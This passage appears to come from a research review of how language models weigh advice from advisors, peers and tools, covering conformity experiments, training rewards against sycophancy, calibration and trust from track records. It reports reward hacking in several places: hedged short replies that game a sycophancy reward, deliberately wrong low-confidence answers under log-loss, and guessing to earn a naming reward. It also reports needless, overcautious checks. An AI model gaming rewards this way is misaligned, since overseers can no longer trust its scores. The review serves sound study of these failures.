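new probability of any other answer y ∝ q(y)^w

The exponent w, the prior weight, sets how much of its earlier opinion the model keeps. With w = 1, the odds between any two answers the advisor did not name stay the same, as Bayes' rule requires. With w = 0, the model uses none of its earlier opinion. The term φ, the evidence tilt, is how strongly the advice pushes the model toward the named answer. For an ideal executor, φ is the logarithm of the factor by which the advice multiplies the odds, so the advisor in the earlier four-option example has φ = ln 12, or about 2.5.

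In real models, the tilt has several parts. One is the model's own assessment of the suggested answer, multiplied by a "recruitment gain" that sets how much the assessment affects the decision. The others depend on how the suggestion reached the model, how competent the model is at the problem, and details such as the size of the error.

In the nine models that did the arithmetic test, w, the weight on the prior, lay between 0.20 and 0.65. It was lower, between 0 and 0.44, when the value came as tool output. In the earlier example, the executor had nearly ruled out D (0.02, against 0.6 for A), so advice naming D should have raised the odds of D against A only to 0.4. With w = 0.4 and the same tilt, those odds would be about 3 and the executor would switch to D. An executor with a low prior weight therefore loses much of its protection against suggestions it has good reason to think wrong.

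Because w is above zero, a model is still most easily persuaded by suggestions it already finds plausible, which makes errors it shares with its advisor dangerous. Kawada and Kellis found each model's most common wrong answer to a problem and compared how often the model accepted that answer with how often it accepted other wrong values of similar size. Gemma-4-31B accepted its most common wrong answer 65% of the time and the other values 6% of the time. The two largest Llama models accepted theirs 99% of the time and the other values about 65% of the time.

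The same pattern appears in more recent models. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, had six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose words to fill blanks in sentences. They repeated each question 100 times, with and without a group of peers that preferred the word the model chose less often. Ten peers shifted the choice by 49 percentage points toward a word the model had also written unprompted, by 30 points toward a new word with a similar meaning, and by almost nothing toward a word with a very different meaning. For words the model had also written unprompted, the average shift was smallest for Claude Opus 5.5, at 33 points, and largest for Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 73. The test used only ten sentences, and many of these shifts were not mistakes, because several words can suit the same blank.

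Additional peers have less and less effect. In the word test, a single peer produced a shift of 22 points, and the effect barely grew between five peers and ten. Kawada and Kellis found that a second message naming the same answer moved models less than the first, and that an exact repeat added little. Discounting agreement is sensible if the advisors share errors, but the formula produces the same discount for independent advisors. This is because the model gives less weight to advice that matches an opinion it already holds, even if that opinion came from earlier advice.

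The formula is approximate because it assumes that advice raises the probability of only the suggested answer, but in the arithmetic test advice also raised the probability of nearby values. The formula predicts whether a model will adopt a suggestion better than it predicts the full set of probabilities.

### Where help turns into harm

The effect of a suggestion on accuracy depends on how well the model would have done alone. Kawada and Kellis estimated the models' unaided accuracy from 48 attempts at each problem, then showed them a near miss, a wrong value close to the right one. On problems the models almost never solved alone, the near miss raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%, presumably because it showed roughly where the answer lay. It lowered the share to 22% on problems they had solved 76% of the time, and to 41% on problems they had always solved.

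In eight of the nine models there was a single point at which the near miss stopped helping and began to hurt. It came when the model's success rate alone was between 16% and 47%. For advice that is sometimes right, they derive the reliability at which consulting the advisor breaks even:

break-even reliability = (accuracy alone − accuracy with wrong advice) ÷ (accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice)

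The models solved some problems 76% of the time. If right advice would raise this to 95%, and accuracy after wrong advice is 22%, the break-even reliability is (0.76 − 0.22) ÷ (0.95 − 0.22), or 74%. An advisor that was right 70% of the time would therefore make the executor less accurate, although an ideal executor would never do worse with free advice. For five of the nine models, there was a range of problems on which even an advisor that was always right would have lowered accuracy.

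With an advisor that is right 80% of the time and otherwise gives near misses, and with problems spread evenly over the middle range of difficulty, every model was still more accurate overall when it always consulted the advisor than when it never did. Compared with consulting only when it helped, always consulting lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 points, while never consulting lowered it by 18 to 35 points.

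### Checking an answer and using the check

A model might avoid these losses by checking each suggestion before accepting it. Kawada and Kellis tested this on logic puzzles with 8 to 14 true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that the values must satisfy. Finding a solution is hard, but checking a proposed one only requires going through the list. Each model judged proposed solutions that broke at least one condition. In separate trials, the model had to solve the puzzle itself, with the same solutions given as suggestions from a tool or a user.

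Eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of the bad solutions when asked to judge them, and the twelfth rejected 73%. When given the same solutions as suggestions while solving the problems, the models adopted 93% to 100% of those they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted all of the bad solutions, even though it had rejected all of them as a judge.

However, the judge could write out its reasoning, while the solver could reply only with an answer. In the tool trials, the solver was also told to use the tool. When the judge was limited to a one-word verdict, ten of the twelve models could hardly tell good solutions from bad, so the solver may have been unable to check solutions under the same restriction. Gemma-4-31B allows a fairer comparison because its one-word verdicts were better than chance, and it still adopted 97% of the solutions it had rejected in those verdicts.

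Later trials on physics and biology problems allowed the solvers up to 4,096 tokens of working. Ten of the twelve models typically used 33 tokens or fewer. Gemma-4-31B was the exception. It adopted 93% of wrong suggestions when it had to answer at once, 45% in the one-third of trials where it wrote the least working, and 21% in the one-third where it wrote the most. Models may therefore defer more because they don't check suggestions unless the task demands it than because they ignore checks they have completed.

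Evidence from inside the models suggests that some of them, including Llama-3.1-8B, have information about whether a suggestion is wrong but barely use it. In the arithmetic test, a suggestion whose last digit is wrong can't be right. Kawada and Kellis could read whether the last digit was right from the internal activity of both Llama and Gemma-4-E4B, and slightly better from Llama's. When they artificially strengthened or weakened that signal, the share of suggestions Gemma accepted moved from 37% to 53%, while Llama's hardly changed.

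A model's own account of its checking is also weak evidence. Before answering 60 problems, Llama-3.1-8B judged the suggested value correct on 58 of them. The researchers then altered its internal state so that it rejected all 60 suggestions. When asked again, it called all 60 incorrect, changing its verdict to match its answers.

### Decisions with a known best action

None of these experiments gave the models enough information to work out how much to trust their advisors. The 324 scenarios in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) did, because they stated every relevant probability and cost. Each scenario has three decisions about an imperfect partner, and a program can calculate the action with the lowest expected cost at each step, taking into account its effect on later steps.

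In one scenario, the model must complete three jobs of types X, Y and X. For each job, it can delegate to the partner, which is free but may fail, or buy a backup that always succeeds. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at X. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a poor one 30%. After the first job, a software update has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's skill at X, making it equally likely to be good or poor.

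If the first job succeeds, the chance that the partner is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5%. The possible update lowers it to 72.5%, which gives a 73.5% chance of success on the last job. A failure there would cost 12 units, so the expected cost of delegating is 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, less than the backup's 3.5. If the first job fails, the expected cost of delegating rises to 5.88, so the model should buy the backup. The result of the Y job is irrelevant.

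Across the seven models tested, the share of best choices ranged from 80.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of scenarios with all three choices right ranged from 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B to 96.9% for Sol. Some of Qwen's errors were replies that the scoring program could not read, but Haiku had no unreadable replies and still got all three choices right in only 58.3% of scenarios. At least one current model can therefore rely on an advisor nearly as well as possible when given the rules.

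Many of the other models' errors were needless tests. In 74 scenarios the model could pay to test one of two partners before work began, and in 32 of these the best choice was not to test. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26 and Sol in none. The seven models bought 108 needless tests in total, of which 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have changed a later decision. In another case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that saved 0.046. Models less often skipped a test worth buying. Haiku skipped 8 of the 42 such tests, and Qwen skipped 5.

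This looks like the opposite of the logic-puzzle result, where the solver adopted suggestions without running an available check that would have changed its answer. The scenario models ran checks that could not change their answers. In both cases, the models failed to consider whether checking could affect their decision. How often an executor verifies its advice would therefore be a poor measure of how well it handles that advice.

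Chu and Huang also measured separately whether a model reacts to evidence and whether it chooses the best action. They wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed in what had happened with the partner, or in the process behind it, and asked for the next decision in each. The best action differed between the two histories in 31 pairs and was the same in five. Sonnet 5 changed or kept its action as it should have in all 36 pairs, but it chose the best action in both histories in only 31 of the 36.

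A pair of cases about contracts shows the difference. The cheapest choice overall is to keep the ordinary contract if a partner's work passes a quality check, and to pay more for one that rewards performance if it fails. Sonnet and Gemini bought the performance contract after the pass and an even more expensive guarantee after the failure. They were right to become more cautious after the failure, but they were too cautious in both cases. Measuring only the change in their choices would have missed this error.

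Giving the models better estimates of the partner did not reliably fix such errors. In 24 of the scenarios, the researchers also supplied the exact probabilities that follow from the evidence. GPT-6 Luna then corrected four wrong decisions but changed three right ones to wrong, and Haiku corrected six but changed five to wrong. These models therefore had some difficulty choosing an action even when they were given the correct probabilities.

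Models also differed in how they learned about partners. In 15 scenarios, the best first move cost slightly more in the short term but revealed how well a partner worked. Sol made that move in all 15, Sonnet in one and Haiku in none. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, Sonnet always got the information when it could pay for an audit, but never when getting it meant dividing the work differently.

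### Scripted peers and short answers

The peers in the conformity experiments mostly gave bare answers, while an advisor like Anthropic's writes several hundred tokens about a transcript it has read. Real advice contains specific claims that an executor can test against a file or a program's output, which could make good advice easier to recognize. The detail could also make bad advice more persuasive, since even an empty reason had a small effect on average.

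Scripting also removes the usual link between a question's difficulty and an advisor's errors. To measure Resistance, Hussain and Nielbo made the peers wrong on every question the model had answered correctly, including easy ones that a real advisor would seldom miss. Their rates measure how models respond to wrong advice. To predict the effect on an executor's accuracy, a developer would also need to know how often the advisor is wrong and on which questions.

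With multiple-choice questions, researchers can easily count changed answers, but they can't test how a model handles advice that is partly right. An executor writing software can follow the first step of a plan, see a test fail, and then either drop the rest or go back to the advisor with the error message. Neither Hussain and Nielbo nor Kawada and Kellis let a model do this, and both teams switched off the extended reasoning that developers often use for such work. Chu and Huang allowed a sequence of decisions and tested newer models, but their prompts included the rules that each partner follows, which an executor at work would not know.

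## Rewarding a model for taking good advice and refusing bad advice

The prompts that Hussain and Nielbo tested made models more or less deferential, but no better at telling good advice from bad. Training could work better because an executor can practise on thousands of suggestions, though what it learns depends on how many of them are right.

### Copying against checking

Suppose an executor that trains with an outcome reward is right 60% of the time alone and has a rough check, such as a quick test, that passes 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. It can copy the advice, ignore it, or check it and fall back on its own answer when the check fails. If a share *a* of the advice is right, checking succeeds at the rate

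a × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) + (1 − a) × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 + 0.54a

| Share of advice that is right | Copy | Check | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.528 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.906 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.933 | 0.60 |

When 90% of the advice is right, checking saves 4.2 of every 100 tasks by catching wrong advice and loses 3.6 by rejecting right advice. The net gain of 0.6 is so small that a mild penalty for long answers would cancel it. When more than about 91% of the advice is right, copying earns more reward than checking. When only half is right, checking saves 21 tasks in 100 and loses 2. The reward and the check are the same in all these cases, so the mix of good and bad advice in training determines how deferential the executor becomes.

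A developer may notice the problem only after changing the advisor. An executor that learned to copy an advisor that is right 90% of the time would score 0.50 with one that is right half the time, which is worse than having no advisor and 19 points below an executor that checks the advice. An executor that practised on advice that was right 20% of the time would learn to ignore it, and would stay at 0.60 with an advisor that could have raised its score to 0.906.

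The reward favors copying even more when the executor and advisor tend to make the same mistakes. The formula assumes that the executor's own answer is right 60% of the time, whether the advice is right or wrong. Suppose instead that 90% of the advice is right, and the executor's own answer is right 63% of the time when the advice is right and 30% when it is wrong. The executor's average is still 60%, but checking now scores 0.888, less than copying.

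### Models trained on one-sided help

Experiments with users' answers and written hints show similar effects. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used training examples in which a user correctly gives the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms the answer. The model learned to confirm wrong answers too, as in earlier work by Azarbal and colleagues.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) compared two models. One always trained with a full written solution as a hint, and the other got the hint only after failing without it. The always-hinted model did slightly better when both had a correct hint at test time, but worse when they had no hint or when the researchers shuffled the hint's steps.

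Outcome reward offers some protection, because an attempt that follows a bad hint to a wrong answer receives no reward. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) attributes the limited damage from corrupted hints to this and to its use of partial hints. Models averaged 62.6 in later tests when the researchers gradually withdrew hints during training, and 60.8 when the hints stayed fixed. A lower score after training with fixed hints is what we would expect if models came to depend on hints, although the paper presents the result as evidence that they do not.

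Some training against deference is one-sided in the other direction. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) built its sycophancy training set from questions in which the user prefers a wrong answer. It measured how often models picked a suggested answer and how accurate they were when nobody suggested one. Neither measure would show whether a model had stopped accepting correct suggestions.

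### Refusals that are too rare to reward

If an executor almost never refuses advice, training has almost no refusals to reinforce. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how much practice a rare action needs. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The games had no advisor, but when the key failed, the models faced a similar choice between following a habit and acting on the evidence against it.

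For a lock that changes 5% of the time, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a change at 57% after two failures, and the hammer is then the better choice. The models chose it in 56% of such cases before reinforcement learning and in 77% after training with GRPO and an outcome reward. After a single failure, when the key was still the better choice, training reduced how often they chose the hammer from 22% to 10%. Their choices improved, but their probabilities of choosing the hammer moved away from the ideal beliefs because the reward depended only on choices. An executor trained this way might handle its usual advisor well but lack the accurate confidence it would need to adjust to a new one.

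None of 90 training runs learned to switch to the hammer when the switch made up at most 1 in 232 decisions in the original games, and training made it even rarer. A model can learn a new action from a GRPO group only if at least one attempt in the group uses the action and succeeds, so the researchers calculated in advance the expected number of such groups in each run. One in ten runs learned the switch when that number was about 10, half when it was about 35, and nine in ten when it was about 80.

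This count can be applied to advice. Suppose an executor refuses 1% of wrong suggestions and is right in 60% of those cases. On a task with wrong advice, a group of eight attempts has a 4.7% chance of containing a successful refusal. If 10% of the advice is wrong, it would take about 7,400 tasks to produce 35 such groups. If half is wrong, it would take about 1,500. The threshold of 35 comes from one synthetic puzzle and one training recipe, but any executor needs enough tasks with wrong advice to practise refusing it. Some of these tasks can be repeats. Showing the puzzle models the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10.

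### Persuasion-Balanced Training

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) built training data with both good and bad advice. Two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, first answered a trivia question separately and then argued about it, for up to four turns in all. At each turn the model wrote several alternative replies under different instructions, such as to argue from logic, hold firm or give way, which produced a tree of possible conversations.

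A reply earned one point if its answer was right, plus the scores of all the replies that followed from it. The researchers paired replies to the same message that gave different answers, and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. Pairs that favored holding firm outnumbered pairs that favored giving way, so the researchers discarded some of the former to balance the set. They then fine-tuned models on the preferred replies and applied direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one.

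The test used new conversations. In half of them, the model had the right answer and was challenged on it. In the other half, the model had a wrong answer and its partner offered the right one. The results for Llama-3.1-70B are averages of three training runs.

| Training pairs | Keeps a right answer | Adopts a right answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Giving way only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
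| Holding firm only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

The one-sided versions overcorrect because a crude rule fits all their training data. For the model trained only on holding firm, that rule is "never change your answer", and none of its examples contradict it. The researchers also selected the best version of each one-sided model using validation examples of the same type, which would favor the crude rule again. In some runs the model trained only on holding firm stopped answering questions, so on average it didn't even keep more right answers. In one conversation its partner correctly said that Martin Peters had scored in the 1966 World Cup final, but the model insisted that the goal was an own goal by a German player.

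The failure would not have shown up in a test that only challenged the models' answers. When the researchers replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained model's accuracy fell by 33 points, while the accuracy of the model trained to hold firm fell by only 0.4 points. But the model trained to hold firm had started at 43.9%, compared with 73.1% for the untrained model. The model with balanced training started at 73.2%, and its accuracy did not fall.

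Balanced training improved both scores in the two Llama models, which none of Hussain and Nielbo's prompts did on average. In Mistral-7B, it raised the share of right answers the model kept from 25% to 53% but lowered the share it adopted from 66% to 59%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the choices of the trained executor, Llama-3.1-8B, to find out how it decided when to switch answers. They could predict 96% of its choices from the probabilities it gave to its current answer and to the alternative. Including how confident either side sounded barely improved the predictions. The executor had therefore learned to adopt whichever answer it found more plausible, a policy that doesn't account for the advisor's reliability or for errors the two models share.

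Balanced training still helped when the 70B model had a weaker partner. Before this training, when the 70B model discussed questions with the 8B model, the team's accuracy was 8.7 points lower if the wrong model spoke first. Training the 70B model removed most of that difference and raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%.

### KAIROS

In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, supervised fine-tuning and GRPO on a quiz benchmark called KAIROS. The executor sees four earlier rounds of the quiz, then a new question with answers from three to six peers. The researchers first record the executor's own answer and then base the peers' answers on it. Each peer is equally likely to agree with the executor, give a tempting wrong alternative, or act as an "easy" opponent. An easy opponent gives the right answer if the executor was wrong,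 and the least plausible wrong answer if it was right. Each peer is therefore right only about a third of the time.

KAIROS has four measures:

- Accuracy is the share of questions the executor gets right.
- Utility is the share of its initially wrong answers that become right once it has seen the peers' answers.
- Resistance is the share of its initially right answers that stay right.
- Robustness is the change in accuracy when peers are present, divided by accuracy alone.

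Utility and resistance here cover all questions, including those where the peers agreed with the executor or with nobody, so they are not directly comparable with Hussain and Nielbo's scores, which separate right advice from wrong.

The benchmark also gives each peer a "trust level", which is how often that peer agreed with the executor in earlier rounds. A peer that always agreed would have full trust, even if both were wrong every time. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to teach models which peers are reliable.

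Song and colleagues trained five Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models learned to reproduce the right answer after a prompt that included the peers. For GRPO, the researchers varied whether they included peers in the prompt, whether they told the model to use ordinary reasoning or an internal debate, what they rewarded, and whether they trained on all questions or only difficult ones. The table averages the five models over four kinds of question. Its GRPO row shows the most accurate version, which used peers, ordinary reasoning and an outcome reward.

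| Training | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with peers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 52.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.1% | 45.1% |
| GRPO | 65.6% | 60.7% |

GRPO raised both figures by more than 8 points, so the models mostly became better at answering the questions, and the peers still lowered their scores by about 5 points. According to the paper's abstract, GRPO made models less robust, but the average losses in its appendix are nearly the same, at 7.3% for versions trained with peers and 7.7% for untrained models.

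Leaving peers out of training did make models more vulnerable. On a set of logic questions, Qwen2.5-7B trained without peers scored 83.5% alone but 65.3% with peers present. After training with peers, it scored 76.7% alone and 74.3% with them present. Training with peers also lowered accuracy alone somewhat on the programming and mathematics questions, while improving performance with peers present.

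Supervised fine-tuning seems to have taught models to copy their peers. After fine-tuning, the smallest Llama model corrected 94.5% of its errors when peers gave the right answer, up from 44.1%. But fine-tuned models generally did worse than before when peers proposed a tempting wrong answer. Training gave the models the right answer but not a way to recognize it, and they could often produce it easily by repeating a peer.

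One GRPO variation trained only on questions that the model had at first answered wrongly. With peers present, Qwen2.5-14B scored 54.2% on the logic questions after this training, compared with 82.3% after training on all questions. Song and colleagues suggest that filtering removes useful variety. Another possible explanation, based on the copying example, is that the model's first answer is always wrong in the filtered data, so keeping it never earns a reward.

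Prompting did not solve the problem either. Telling models to be confident and independent left their average with peers unchanged at 52.4%, and asking them to reflect lowered it to 48.2%.

### Separate rewards for accepting and resisting

If a developer knows which training suggestions are right, the reward can include a bonus for accepting those and another for refusing the rest. Too large a bonus for refusing can teach the executor to ignore all advice. In the copying example with half the advice right, suppose the executor gets an extra *b* whenever it refuses wrong advice, whatever answer it then gives. Ignoring all advice earns 0.60 + 0.5*b* and checking earns 0.69 + 0.35*b*, so ignoring earns more when *b* is above 0.6.

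With an equal bonus for accepting right advice, checking is still the best policy in this balanced mix. The added bonus does not fix a mix in which 90% of the advice is right. The model then has nine times as many chances to earn the bonus for accepting as the bonus for refusing, and bonuses above 0.3 make copying the best policy. The developer would have to give more weight to the rare wrong suggestions or include more of them.

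Extra reward terms can also encourage the wrong behavior. One of the KAIROS rewards gave credit for an internal debate between distinct "voices", which a model can write without judging its peers any better. Training with this reward and the matching prompt gave an average accuracy of 57.4% with peers, below the 60.7% for plain outcome reward.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, used five terms to train models against pressure from users. Each prompt contains a question, a passage of evidence and a user who asserts an opinion, sometimes with a claim of authority. The evidence supports the user in one version and contradicts the user in the other. The reward compares the model's answer with a reference answer, which a model gave to the same question and evidence without the user. The terms work as follows:

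- Pressure resistance falls when the new answer contradicts the reference.
- Context fidelity rises when the new answer supports the reference.
- Position consistency pays for taking the evidence's side against the user, because a vague answer could otherwise score fairly well.
- An agreement penalty applies to hedging and to endorsing the user's opinion.
- Factual correctness adds weight to the right answer in mathematics and physics.

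In early runs, models still learned to earn reward with short, hedged replies, which averaged under 60 tokens by step 400. The researchers stopped this by fine-tuning on the reference answers first and limiting how far training could change the policy. In the final version, sycophancy fell on all of their own measures, but those use the same automatic comparison of answers as the reward. Stronger evidence comes from a separate benchmark, where sycophancy fell by up to 17 points when prompts suggested a wrong answer in ways that did not appear in training.

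This reward would work less well for training an executor to use an advisor. The agreement penalty applies even when the evidence supports the user, so it can discourage justified agreement. The reference answer may also be wrong, and outside mathematics and physics the reward then favors the wrong answer. Ignoring the user makes sense in these prompts because the user's assertion of authority contains no evidence. An advisor's suggestion usually contains some, and an executor that ignored the advice would gain nothing from it.

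How much a model can reason before answering affects what any of these reward terms can teach it. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model cannot finish its reasoning, giving in to a challenge and correcting a real mistake behave like a single tendency to change the answer, so suppressing one also suppresses the other. When the model can reply in full, they behave as separate tendencies. A bonus for resisting challenges is therefore more likely to teach stubbornness if training cuts replies short.

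### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A reward can also pay an executor for knowing how likely its answer is to be right, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani and colleagues. The model states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with its answer, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the likeliest answer and reporting its confidence honestly.

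In the copying example, where 90% of the advice is right, this reward increases the advantage of checking over copying to 0.029, from 0.006 with outcome reward alone. Copying with a stated confidence of 0.9 earns 0.81. Checking earns 0.839 because the executor can state one confidence for answers that pass, which are right 96% of the time, and another for the rest, which are right 60% of the time. An executor that copies is still well calibrated as long as it keeps the same advisor. If that advisor were replaced by one that is right half the time, the executor would continue to state 0.9, and its average reward would drop to 0.09.

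The form of the penalty also matters. Log-loss, a common alternative, grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it can reward a model for giving wrong answers with almost no confidence. With equal weight on correctness and log-loss, an honest answer that is 60% likely to be right earns about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero earns about 0. The model therefore earns more by answering wrong on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier version avoids this because an honest answer earns p² on average, which is never negative. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) demonstrated confidence reward hacking on practical datasets.

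*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a confidence reward to train models that revise their answers after seeing their peers' answers. Five copies of one model debate a question for five rounds, each giving an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10. Training with GRPO rewards right answers and accurate confidence. The confidence term is a scaled form of log-loss, so whether giving up earns more reward depends on how the two terms are weighted. The reported accuracies show no sign that the models gave up.

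The researchers also trained a version on correctness alone. When both versions started from a varied set of answers, the one with the confidence reward scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons, covering two models and six datasets. The average gain was 1.4 points, but the difference was under one point in half of the comparisons. In a separate analysis of Qwen2.5-7B, debates with the confidence reward corrected more wrong answers and kept more right ones than ordinary debates did.

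All the peers in these debates were copies with the same training, so answers stated with high confidence were usually more likely to be right. An executor that learned to rely on stated confidence could put too much trust in an outside advisor that is confident about everything.

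## Learning an advisor's reliability from its track record

An executor that can't judge a suggestion may still know how often the advisor was right before. The advisor's track record, meaning its past suggestions and evidence of whether they were right, can also expose an advisor that is confident about everything. Estimating reliability from this record takes only simple arithmetic, but getting a language model to use it has been harder.

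### Counting right and wrong advice

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed an estimate for online commerce that also suits advisors. It starts by treating every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *s* right suggestions and *f* wrong ones, the probabilities of the possible values follow a curve called a Beta distribution, whose average is

estimated reliability = (s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2)

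An advisor that is right four times out of five would produce these estimates:

| Latest suggestion | None yet | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The final estimate is below 0.8 because five suggestions are weak evidence. If 40 out of 50 suggestions had been right, the estimate would be 0.79, and the curve would be about a third as wide. For a single decision, the executor needs only the curve's average, which it can use as *r* in the earlier comparison with its own confidence. The width matters when the executor is deciding whether to spend resources on learning more about the advisor.

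As ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) point out, this model assumes that reliability never changes. A developer may update the advisor, or the tasks may become harder. A common remedy is a forgetting factor, which shrinks both counts before each new outcome. Suppose an advisor gives 20 right suggestions, and then an update makes it wrong every time:

| Outcomes so far | No forgetting | Forgetting factor 0.9 |
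|---|---|---|
| 20 right | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Then 3 wrong | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Then 6 wrong | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Then 9 wrong | 0.68 | 0.38 |

An executor with a confidence of 0.7 in its own answers would stop following this advisor after three wrong suggestions if it uses forgetting, and after nine if it doesn't.

Forgetting also discards useful evidence about an advisor whose reliability is steady. With a factor of 0.9, the two counts never add up to more than 10, so the estimate stays noisy however long the record is. It also stays between 1/12 and 11/12, the same limits that *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) gives for its negotiating agents. An executor that was 95% sure of its own answer would therefore never switch, even if its advisor had always been right. In the negotiation paper, a language model only counts good and bad events in each transcript, and ordinary code calculates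 the trust score.

If an advisor gives no suggestions for a while, shrinking the counts moves the estimate of its reliability back toward 0.5. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) also shrinks the two starting values of 1, which widens the curve but leaves the estimate unchanged.

### How models respond to a teammate's record

Some language models adjust how much they trust a teammate based on its record, without any formula. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Yujiao Chen (2026) tested six models in an escape game where three copies of a model and one scripted teammate each know part of a password. A player must pay a coin to check another player's part. A player who submits a wrong password dies, and if nobody submits a password, a random player dies. Chen compared how often each model checked its teammates' parts with and without a memory of earlier games.

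When the scripted teammate was always right, four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, but Gemini 2.5 Flash only went from 6.2 to 5.7.

The models did more than count errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at a teammate that had failed in two consecutive early games, but only 24% when the two failures were far apart, about the same as after a single failure. A model that only counted failures would treat both patterns alike. One that gave older failures less weight would check the teammate more when the failures were spread out, because one of them was more recent. Chen suggests that models remember the record as a short story, in which two failures in a row look like a pattern. Each of these conditions had only ten runs.

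### The Flip and All Wrong tests

In Chen's game, a player can't see a teammate's answer without paying, so the teammate's track record is the main evidence. An executor normally sees the advice and may judge it by how plausible it looks. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GRPO with an outcome reward teaches models to use the track record when they can also see the advice.

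Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B were trained on mathematics and programming questions that two peers also answered. One peer was right in all five earlier rounds and in the current round, and the other was always wrong. The prompt listed the peers' earlier answers without marking them right or wrong, so the model had to grade them itself. For the current question, one version of the prompt showed only the peers' answers, and another also showed their reasoning.

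After training, the researchers changed how the peers answered in the current round. In the Flip test, the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the other peer gave the right one. A model that relied on the record would lose accuracy, while one that ignored it would do about as well as before. In the All Wrong test, both peers were wrong, so the model could succeed only by solving the problem itself. The results on mathematics were as follows.

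| Model and what it saw | Normal | Flip | All Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answers only | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen, answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Llama, answers only | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.5% |
| Llama, answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |

A model that followed only the record would have fallen from 100% to 0% in the Flip test. The largest drop on either subject was 10.8 points, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to pool the current answers and mostly ignored the record. The Flip figures are imprecise because the test was probably small. Every mathematics score is a multiple of 1/37, which suggests 37 questions, so the 10.8-point drop would be only four questions.

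The All Wrong result is much clearer, because Qwen's fall from 73.0% to 5.4% would mean it went from 27 right answers to 2. The same model solved 64.9% of the questions when it trained and worked without peers, so they were not too hard for it. Training with peers had taught it to choose between their two answers, which worked well during training because one of them was always right. Using the record would have meant grading ten old answers first, while picking the more plausible current answer was a more direct way to earn reward.

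### Estimating trust before seeing the question

*Epistemic Context Learning* tries to fix this by splitting the work into two stages. In the trust stage, the model sees only the history and writes a summary of each peer's reliability. In the answer stage, it sees this summary, the new question and the peers' current answers, but not the history. The model judges each peer before seeing that peer's current answer, so a plausible answer can't influence the judgment.

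Rewarding only the outcome gives the trust stage a weak signal, because a good summary can still lead to a wrong answer. So the researchers also tried rewarding the trust stage itself. The model had to finish by naming the most reliable peer, and earned a point if it was right. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy after each kind of training.

| Training | Mathematics, answers only | Mathematics, with reasoning | Programming, answers only | Programming, with reasoning |
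|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, outcome reward | 73.0% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| One stage, with naming reward | 62.2% | 75.7% | 55.4% | 82.4% |
| Two stages, outcome reward | 75.7% | 94.6% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| Two stages, with naming reward | 81.1% | 100% | 89.2% | 100% |

The reward for naming the reliable peer helped only in the two-stage version. In the single-stage version, the model could earn this reward by guessing from the current answers which peer was reliable. The researchers describe this as reward hacking.

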